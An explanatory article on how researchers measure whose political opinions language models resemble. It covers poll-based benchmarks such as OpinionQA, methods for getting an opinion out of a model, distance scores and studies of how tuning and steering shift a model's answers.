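# Whose opinions a language model reflects, and how steering changes them

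## What it means for a language model to reflect someone's opinions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about matters with no agreed right answer, such as abortion, taxes, immigration and religion. The answers resemble the views of some people more than those of others. Since about 2022, computer scientists and political scientists have been measuring that resemblance, looking for its causes and trying to change it. Much of their work concerns the United States and the left-right political spectrum, and much of it takes its questions from opinion polls.

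One such question is whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most cases, illegal in most cases or illegal in all cases. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 8,512 US adults this question in January 2026. Hartig, Cerda and Kallo (2026), in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*, report that 84% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents chose a "legal" answer. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 36% chose a "legal" answer and 63% an "illegal" one. Among all adults, 60% chose a "legal" answer and 38% an "illegal" one.

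### From next words to an opinion distribution

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) writes this as p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given all the tokens before it. In the paper's example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but less likely to follow "Can you eat". To produce a whole answer, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

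Suppose a researcher gives a model the Pew question, with the options lettered A to D, and reads off the probabilities for the next token. In this invented example, A ("legal in all cases") gets 0.48, B 0.24, C 0.06 and D 0.02, for a total of 0.80. The other 0.20 goes to words that aren't on the list, such as the "As" that opens "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Dividing each of the four probabilities by 0.80 gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.075 and 0.025, which add up to 1.

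Those four numbers are the model's *opinion distribution* on this question. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who chose each option, and the group we compare the model with is the *reference population*. The invented model puts 90% on the two "legal" answers, which is nearer to the Democrats' 84% than to the public's 60% or the Republicans' 36%. We could also use religious groups as the reference population. Pew Research Center found that 82% of religiously unaffiliated Americans and 24% of White evangelical Protestants chose a "legal" answer, so the same output could be described as Democratic or secular, and we can't tell which from a single question.

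The two percentages also measure different things. Pew's 84% is the share of people who gave a particular answer, while the model's 90% is the probability that a text continues in a certain way. Comparing them is a convention that doesn't assume the model contains a crowd of voters or is 90% sure of anything.

### Base models and tuned models

The probabilities depend on how far the developer has trained the model. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, mostly from the internet. When given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions, since web pages contain both. A *tuned model* is a base model that the developer has trained further to behave as an assistant. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, list the common methods for this further training: imitating example answers, learning from comparisons in which one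 answer is preferred to another, and reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely.

In human feedback training, companies hire annotators to mark a model's outputs as good or bad, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they liked. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that the opinions of the annotators, and of the company that instructs them, can enter the model this way. No one has to intend this. If annotators find one style of answer about gun laws slightly more reasonable, that preference enters the data along with their preference for correct spelling. Liu and colleagues trained base models on mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority answers in known proportions. When the models answered without reasoning first, they leaned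 further toward the larger side than the mixture did, at least on questions that the training had covered.

Comparisons of base and tuned models suggest that tuning changes whose opinions a model reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while those of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well-off and well educated. These models are long out of date, but *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a shift in the same direction. It measured base models at close to zero political bias and their instruction-tuned versions clearly to the left of them. The near-zero result deserves some suspicion because the base models gave poorer answers, which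 made the estimates for them more uncertain.

Tuning also makes a model's answers less varied. One of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99, even on topics that divide every group of humans. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were further from the target distributions than the corresponding base models on every task it tried, and attributed much of the gap to these "spiky" outputs. So a tuned model can favour a different answer from the public, and do so with a unanimity that no real population shows.

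### What it resembles, whether it moves, and whether it should

Work on this subject mixes three questions that have separate answers.

Santurkar and colleagues use *representativeness* to mean how closely a model's output resembles a population's answers by default, when the prompt does not mention who is asking or what role to play. It is always relative to a particular population, such as US adults, Catholics, or Green voters.

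*Steering* is any deliberate attempt to move a model's output toward the opinions of a chosen group. The simplest method is a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a member of that group ("pretend you are a Democrat"). Researchers also alter the model's internal numerical state while it writes, or train it further on chosen answers. A model's *steerability* is how closely it matches the target group after steering. A single default distribution cannot match both the Democrats' 84% and the Republicans' 36% on abortion, but a steerable model can match each in turn. A model can therefore have a strong default lean and still be highly steerable.

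Measuring a language model's output can't establish whether it should resemble, or move toward, any particular group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues offer their scores as a probe and warn against treating them as a target, since a perfect match with some groups would mean reproducing racist views. Their policy brief on the same work leaves open whether and when models should match human opinions at all. Still, it is easy to go from measuring a gap to judging it. In a Stanford HAI article, Shibani Santurkar says that models "should be more closely aligned" with human opinion, then a few paragraphs later declines to call either a liberal or a conservative lean good or bad.

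### Why researchers write "reflect"

Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" but explain in a footnote that they do not believe language models have opinions of their own. In their view, the models reflect the opinions of the people involved in making them.

One reason for the caution is that a small change in wording can reverse a model's answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. It agreed when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Changes this small produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions tested. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, therefore describe measured positions as "interaction-dependent behavioral outputs" rather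 than fixed properties of a model. Human answers to polls also shift with wording, so instability alone does not prove that a model has no underlying opinions.

A model's positions can also fail to form an outlook that a voter would recognise. Text-davinci-003 was liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a moderate average can hide strong positions on single issues that cancel each other out. Many people also hold such mixtures, and this evidence does not settle whether a model could hold an opinion. Measuring resemblance does not require settling that question, since the text reaches the user either way.

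The word "reflect" can mislead because it suggests that the source of a model's opinions is known, while the studies measure only how closely those opinions resemble a group's. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best were similar to the annotators on an earlier OpenAI project, who were mostly young and college-educated according to published demographics. Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that the annotators caused the match, because the data and workforce behind the commercial models were not public.

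### Refusing and balancing

Many chatbots are built to avoid giving opinions, but a reply that disclaims any opinion can still argue for one side. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models political statements without forcing them to choose an option, then read 100 of the replies that had not picked a side in the required format. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion. Only 6 were outright refusals, while 63 presented arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side only.

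A model's answer can also be very definite even when it comes with a disclaimer. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) asked for numerical answers to nine questions. Before the experiment's fine-tuning, the model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for each of eight questions. Its explanations tended to begin with a statement that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

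Santurkar and colleagues go further and hold that any response to a subjective question, a refusal included, encodes an opinion. That is too strong if it means that every refusal takes a side on abortion. It is right in a more limited sense: someone has to decide which questions an assistant declines, and that decision has political content. In April 2023 Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed a claim then circulating on Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden and refuse one about former President Trump. Either reply alone would have looked harmless. (By early May ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump as well.)

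Balance involves similar decisions. If a developer wants a model's answer on abortion to give equal space to two sides, the developer has chosen to present two positions, although Pew offers four options, and to divide the text evenly, although the public divides 60–38. These choices may be sensible and defensible, but other developers could reasonably make different ones.

### From simulated voters to opinion polls

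The first measurements came from Argyle and colleagues, who hoped that a model's biases might be useful. They tested whether GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, could stand in for survey respondents. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and described each one in a short first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other traits. After each backstory they added "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two candidates' names. They did the same for 2012 and 2020.

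| Election | Republican candidate | Average probability from GPT-3 | Share among survey respondents | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Romney | 0.391 | 0.404 | 85% |
| 2016 | Trump | 0.432 | 0.477 | 87% |
| 2020 | Trump | 0.472 | 0.412 | 89% |

The 2020 result is notable because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included party and ideology, which are enough to guess most people's votes. For strong partisans, the match was 97% in all three years. For independents with no party leaning, whose votes are harder to guess, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, the last barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model has many biases rather than one, and that the text before the question selects among them. Later work on steering took up this idea.

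Other researchers tested models without giving them a backstory. Late in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write the test questions, which made it easier to cover many topics. They found that models trained on human feedback expressed views associated with the left on subjects such as gun rights. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues gave ChatGPT the statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match a voter's answers to party programmes. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, according to TUM (2023), Hartmann's university in Munich, ChatGPT's answers were closest to the Greens' positions, followed closely by the Social Democrats'. This study compared ChatGPT with parties rather than with a sample of people.

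Hartmann's team also used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that is still one of the most common instruments in this field. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on six topics: the respondent's country and the world, the economy, personal social values, wider society, religion, and sex. For each statement the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT scored as left-libertarian, but was noticeably closer to the centre when the team negated the statements.

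The test is quick and its map is easy to read, but critics have questioned its theoretical basis and whether it is slanted. The map also does not show how many people hold views near a given point. Opinion polls provide this information by recording thousands of people's answers to each question, sorted by party, age, religion and income. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew's polls into OpinionQA, a test for comparing the distribution of a language model's answers with the distribution of a group's answers. For example, text-davinci-003's approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. This matched the modal (most common) answer among Democrats, but not the full distribution, because some Democrats disapproved.

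## Getting an opinion out of the model

OpinionQA gives the share of people who chose each answer. To compare a model with those people, researchers also need the model's share for each answer, and the ways of getting these shares are called *elicitation methods*. The choice of method can decide the result. On one set of survey questions, depending on the method, GPT-4 matched the groups it was imitating either much better or much worse than if every option had been given an equal share.

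### Four methods

Early studies mostly used rescaled option probabilities, as in the abortion example above. This method needs only one query per question and has no sampling noise. But some companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities, and the method assumes that the first token is the answer.

Researchers can also count the model's answers, either by asking the same question many times in separate conversations or by asking once for a sequence of 30 answers ("ABBBAABDD…"). Both methods produce individual responses, which survey simulations need. The counts are coarse, though, since each of 30 answers changes an option's share by more than three percentage points.

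It is quicker to ask the model to state percentages, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This works with any chatbot that will comply, but it changes the task from answering the question to estimating how a group would answer it.

Finally, researchers can let the model write freely and then have people, or another model, classify the text as for, against or neutral. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and it lets the model express positions that a fixed set of options would leave out. But the result depends on the classifier's accuracy and on what the researcher asked for, such as a blog post, an essay or a direct opinion.

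### The biased coin

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared option probabilities, 30-answer sequences and stated percentages. They began with a case in which the prompt contained the right answer, telling a model to simulate a coin that lands heads with probability p. The probability the model gave the token "H" was far from p. The results were much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

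*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) later found the same failure in separate calls to a model. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and it answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to "B". So the instruction affected only which single answer the model gave. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls.

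Adding randomness does not solve this. Raising a model's *temperature* setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to come up, but on some of these tasks GPT-4o gave its top answer such a high probability that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked for two responses per call and found that the first was still nearly always the same from call to call. Longer lists work better, perhaps because the model can balance each new answer against the earlier ones in the text. In Jang and colleagues' tests, a list of answers written in one call came within 0.03 of the target on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. None of their eight ways of asking for one answer at a time did better than 0.43.

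### Scores on survey questions

That scale is *total variation distance*, which Meister and colleagues also used. If y_k is the share of a group choosing option k, and ŷ_k is the model's share for the same option, then

TV = ½ Σ_k |y_k − ŷ_k|.

This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, Pew asked Americans whether believing in God is important for being a good and moral person, and 54.8% answered "important" while 45.2% answered "not important". A model that always gives the majority's answer, "important", misses almost half the public and has a distance of ½(0.452 + 0.452) = 0.452. A model that splits its answers evenly has a distance of ½(0.048 + 0.048) = 0.048.

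Meister and colleagues averaged this distance over three sets of questions: 100 divisive ones from OpinionQA, 100 from international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people each rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books. The prompts named the group to imitate, and some also included examples of its answers to similar questions, so the scores measure how closely the models match a named group when asked to imitate it, not how they answer by default. A lower score means a closer match, and giving every option an equal share scores 0.363.

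| Model | Option probabilities | 30-answer sequence | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |

For all three models with reported option probabilities, those probabilities were further from the human answers than equal shares would have been. GPT-4 did worse mainly because it was overconfident. Raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling flattens a distribution when τ is above 1, without changing which option comes first. This reduced GPT-4's distance to the human answers from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3's only from 0.495 to 0.469. Meister and colleagues chose τ by looking at the human answers, however, which a researcher without a survey can't do.

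They call the relative difference between the last two columns the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, which is the sequence distance divided by the stated-percentage distance, minus 1. For GPT-4 this is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or about 21%. The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Opus. Some of the gap comes from having only 30 answers, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from that distribution by 0.115 on average.

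"Knowledge" here means only that the stated percentages are fairly accurate, about as accurate as people's guesses. On the OpinionQA and book questions, crowd workers' estimates of the same groups' answers had a distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's. Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive, since people are poor at judging what the other party thinks and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

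Newer models do better at stating percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The model scored 0.142, about half the 0.271 for giving every answer an equal share. The questions differ from those in the table, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

### Stating an answer and giving it

In 2026, Jang and colleagues still found a gap between the percentages a model states and the answers it gives when sampled. They had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 invented respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from Pew's results, while the percentages GPT-4o gave in a single request, without any respondents, were 0.22 away. When they repeated a sample of the respondent queries 50 times, 57% of the respondent-question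 pairs produced the same answer every time.

Tuning seems to be much of the cause. Jang and colleagues measured the distance from simple target distributions after each training stage of OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every stage. The distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three stages of tuning. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models built specifically to predict human behaviour were an exception to the general pattern, as they tended to do better when sampled than when stating a distribution.

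This suggests using base models to simulate individual respondents. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the idea on three pairs of base and tuned models. They had each model write interview answers, which another model sorted into Pew's categories. The base models were closer to the public in every comparison. They also preserved about 70% of the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the tuned models roughly doubled those differences. But the base models' average distances from the public's answers were between 0.248 and 0.274, hardly better than the 0.271 from giving every answer option an equal share. They looked better on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option.

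The problem with stated percentages is that they may not describe how the model answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three openly available models to respond as typical people from the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the option letter the model was most likely to give with the option that had the highest stated percentage. The two differed on an average of 37% of questions across the models.

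Neither method was clearly better at finding a country's most common answer, but stated percentages came closer to the spread of human answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured spread with *entropy*, scaled so that 0 means one option gets 100% and 1 means all options get equal shares. The human answers averaged 0.77. When the prompt named no country, option probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51, which is far too concentrated, and stated percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87, which is a little too even.

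That flatness can produce odd results. Again with no country named, the percentages stated by one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, were second closest to Mongolia's answers, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly across the options. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.888 for Mongolia, but equal shares for every option would have scored 0.863. For the United States, the model scored 0.892 and equal shares would have scored 0.800. The raw ranking doesn't show that the model beat equal shares by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia.

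Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose mixing the two distributions:

D = w · D_option + (1 − w) · D_stated.

The weight w is chosen to keep the mixture close to the stated percentages, with a penalty when the mixture's top answer is not the most likely letter. Across six models, agreement with the most likely letter rose from 71.6% for the stated percentages to 95.6% for the mixture, but the distance from human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

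The mixture also scores best on the study's own measure, agreement minus distance, but it was built to do what that measure scores. A more independent check used quizzes about everyday culture in 11 countries. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a model's quiz results tracked its closeness to each country better when closeness was calculated from the mixture than from stated percentages. This supports using the mixture to rank countries, although it is a constructed figure that no model produces when asked a question.

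### When the first token is not the answer

*Speak vs. Know* treats the most likely answer letter as the model's behaviour, which is reasonable when the prompt allows only one character. In ordinary use, a chatbot may open with "Sure" or an apology, and the letter probabilities at that position may be a poor guide to the rest of the reply.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions, each with the options in ten different orders. They compared the option letter each model was most likely to output first with the answer in its written reply. The two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch.

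Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most of the models, but showing an example of the format usually increased it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, partly because of the example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

These models are from 2023, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones. But no one can know how large it is in a new model without reading its replies. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except in the one model whose first tokens matched its text. Reading the text takes little effort now that a classifier can do it. Wang and colleagues trained one on about 1,000 labelled replies, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

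### Forced choices

A written answer can still mislead if the prompt forces the model to take a side. Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test, and 10 of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. Without such a prompt, several models hardly ever picked one. Three of the four GPT versions they tested gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the fourth gave a valid answer to only one.

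They then tried increasingly forceful prompts, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 versions gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. GPT-4 almost never did, even with threats, and the Llama 2 models gave valid answers to plain instructions but not to threats. A map of political positions made this way therefore partly reflects which models give valid answers under forceful prompts.

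Wording also mattered. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 map. The wording changed how strongly the model leaned, but it stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

Next they removed the options and asked for text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic axis were to the right.

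Switching in only one direction looks more like a habit of agreeing with whatever the multiple-choice format presents than a change of political outlook, although the free-text prompts may just as well have encouraged disagreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs a five-point agreement scale with open-text answers because a tendency to agree can distort the ratings.

GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself in free text. Across ten versions of the writing prompt, it did so on 13 statements, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice format. Röttger and colleagues conclude that claims about a model's opinions should be limited to a particular setting and backed by tests of different wordings.

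### Realistic writing requests

A local claim is most useful when it covers a setting people actually encounter. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations. They picked out requests for help with writing about political issues and replaced the subject with a blank, keeping the original spelling ("write me a poeem about…"), which gave 3,916 templates. They combined these with 212 issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), to produce 2,490,576 prompts.

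They ran a quarter of these through eight models from 2024. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified every reply, including its own, either as a refusal or as one of five stances ranging from only positive to only negative. It often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never labeled a positive text as negative.

When the requests were neutral, each model took one stance in at least half its replies on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. It was mostly neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and leaned one way on the other 111. Pew's four options on abortion don't include a neutral one. GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which also divide Americans. Some of the one-sided results are uncontroversial, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust.

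When a request named a side, GPT-4o-mini usually followed it, on 167 issues when the side was positive and 197 when it was negative. It often added an unrequested point for the other side. The eight models behaved very similarly. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was more neutral or positive than the others.

To compare the models with voters, *IssueBench* matched 20 issues to yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, a website where visitors vote on policies. It scored each issue from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. They could also be more one-sided than either party's voters. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models scored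 around −0.5.

This is better evidence about the texts users receive than any questionnaire score, but the website's visitors are volunteers, the 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics, and the study can't show why the models lean as they do.

### What to do with refusals

Every method has to deal with replies that contain no answer. With option probabilities, rescaling hides how much probability went to such replies, as it did with the missing 0.20 in the abortion example. Models asked to state percentages may also give no usable answer. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, and left out models that declined or replied in a form that could not be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku declined for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. Dropping such replies could bias a comparison between the candidates.

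Refusal rates depend on the model and on whether the user asks for an opinion or argues a position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested recent models on 38 topics, with three simulated users for each topic. When the users asked directly for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8%. When the users argued a position instead, refusals fell to 1% or less for every model. A researcher who only asks direct questions would therefore miss how readily these models engage with an argument.

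High refusal rates also leave few answers to score. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) has both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label every answer, and excludes answers on which their labels differ. In one comparison, removing 527 refusals and 28 disputed labels left 145 of 700 answers. An average over those 145 describes the model's stance when it takes one, so the refusal rate should be reported with it.

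### Predicting what parties write

Base models don't refuse the way assistants do, but they are hard to survey because their answers vary so much with the wording of the question. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid questions altogether by measuring how well a model predicts real political texts.

Their main measure is *perplexity*. For a text t of L tokens, to which the model assigns the probability P(t),

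PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction. Perplexities from different model families aren't comparable, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Text length also affects perplexity, because later words in a long text are easier to predict. Lerner and Yvon therefore selected texts so that the parties within each language had similar spreads of length, then compared manifestos and speeches in national parliaments.

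Researchers tested five base models and their tuned versions on texts in 37 languages. For ten of these languages, they ranked five families of parties by how well each model predicted their manifestos, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). A model with no consistent pattern would give each family an average rank of 2. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the model, and social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3.

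In European Parliament speeches, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the Socialists and Democrats and 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party. Its perplexity was 21.0 for the Greens, close to the 21.7 for members outside any group. The Eurosceptic group Europe of Freedom and Democracy, at 17.9, was almost as predictable as the two largest groups, so perplexity did not rise or fall steadily from left to right.

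Lerner and Yvon argue that a fair model should predict all parties' speeches equally well. This matters in practice because a model also tends to produce worse translations for the parties whose speeches it predicts poorly. But predicting a text is different from agreeing with it. A party may be hard to predict because it uses an unusual style or discusses unusual subjects, and nobody can separate these explanations without the training data.

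The perplexities of base and tuned models were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 or higher) across the European Parliament groups. Lerner and Yvon take this to mean that tuning hardly changes political fairness. Yet the survey studies described earlier found that tuning moves answers to the left. Both results can hold if tuning changes which positions a model expresses without much changing which parties' language it predicts best.

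### Which method fits which claim

| Claim | Suitable method | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can estimate how a group would answer | Stated percentages | The score for equal shares |
| The model picks a certain option on a questionnaire | Written answers to repeated questions, in several wordings | Refusals, and how often first tokens disagree with the text |
| Simulated respondents vary as real people do | Sampled answers, preferably from a base model | The spread within each group and the differences between groups |
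| People who ask for help with writing get text that leans one way | Realistic requests with classified replies | Refusals and classifier errors |
| A base model is more familiar with some parties' language | Perplexity on the parties' own texts | How the study controlled for length |

Option probabilities remain useful for base models, and for tuned models whose written answers have been shown to match those probabilities. Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't use base-model methods on them. For the chatbots most people use, outsiders are left with the percentages a model states and its written replies, and only the replies show what a user would read.

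## Scoring how closely a model matches a group

After getting a model's opinion distribution on a question, a researcher has to measure how far it is from a group's. Total variation distance compares the two shares for each option separately, so it ignores the order of the options. Most poll answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". OpinionQA's score accounts for that order, and several later studies have reused or adapted it.

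### From Pew's polls to two distributions

Santurkar and colleagues took OpinionQA's 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew polled its American Trends Panel, about 10,000 people whom it recruits from a random sample of US addresses. Each poll covered one theme, such as guns, driverless vehicles, privacy or family life, and had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. Santurkar and colleagues rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one so that each made sense alone, and dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

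Pew also records facts about each respondent. OpinionQA uses 12 of these, including party, ideology, age, income and religion, to define 60 groups. The groups overlap, so a widowed Catholic Republican belongs to at least three.

Polls reach some kinds of people more easily than others, and Pew corrects for this with weights. If people under 30 were 20% of the public but only 10% of a poll's respondents, each of them would count about double. A group's opinion distribution on question q is then

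D_H(q) = Σ_h w_h F(h, q),

where F(h, q) marks the option that person h chose and the weights w_h add up to 1 across the group.

For models, OpinionQA rescales the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, the prompt tells text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat and asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. OpenAI's interface returned natural log probabilities of −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the other two options. Since e^−0.6 is 0.549 and e^−0.8 is 0.449, rescaling gives 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the rest.

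Pew's questions usually include a "refused" option, which doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". OpinionQA leaves it out of both distributions and compares refusal rates separately. Pew's respondents refused 1.5% of the time, and text-davinci-003 refused 2.0% of the time. The rate for j1-grande, a base model from AI21 Labs, was 21%, but that may have little to do with reluctance, because a model that spread its probability evenly over five answer choices would put 20% on "refused".

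The remaining options become whole numbers in Pew's order, so "a great deal" is 1 and "not at all" is 4. If the last option is a hedge, it gets the average of the others, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5.

### The alignment score

OpinionQA measures the gap between two distributions with the *1-Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers by one option costs that share, moving it by two options costs twice as much, and so on. For options numbered 1 to N, the distance between distributions p and q is

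WD(p, q) = Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} | Σ_{j=1}^{k} (p_j − q_j) |.

The inner sum compares the share of answers at or below option k in the two distributions. Any difference is the share that has to move between option k and option k + 1 to make the distributions match, and the outer sum adds up these amounts.

The distance is largest when one distribution has everything on the first option and the other has everything on the last. It is then N − 1. Dividing by this maximum, subtracting from 1 and averaging over a set of questions Q gives the alignment score:

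A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)].

A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical on every question.

Santurkar and colleagues use an example to justify choosing Wasserstein distance over total variation distance. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". The second model disagrees more with the group, but total variation distance is 1 for both models because neither shares any answers with the group. The Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3, which give alignment scores of 0.667 and 0.

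This depends on treating every step between adjacent answers as equally large. The difference between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" counts the same as the difference between "not too much" and "not at all", although respondents may not consider the two differences equal.

### Opposite models with the same score

Suppose 40% of a group chooses the first of four ordered options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. One model gives the reverse split, with 10% on the first option and 40% on the last. Another always gives the group's most common answer, the first option. We score each model by adding up the shares from the first option onward and taking the gaps between its running totals and the group's.

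| Options included | Group | Reversed model | Gap | Modal model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1–2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1–3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Distance | | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

Both models score 1 − 1.00/3 = 0.667.

If the options run from strong support to strong opposition, 70% of the group supports the policy, but the reversed model supports it in only 30% of its answers and the modal model supports it in all of them. So a score of 0.667 can come from a model that usually takes the other side, or from one that always takes the majority's side and leaves out the people who disagree. An average over 1,498 questions can mix both kinds of mismatch, and you can't tell the proportions from the score alone.

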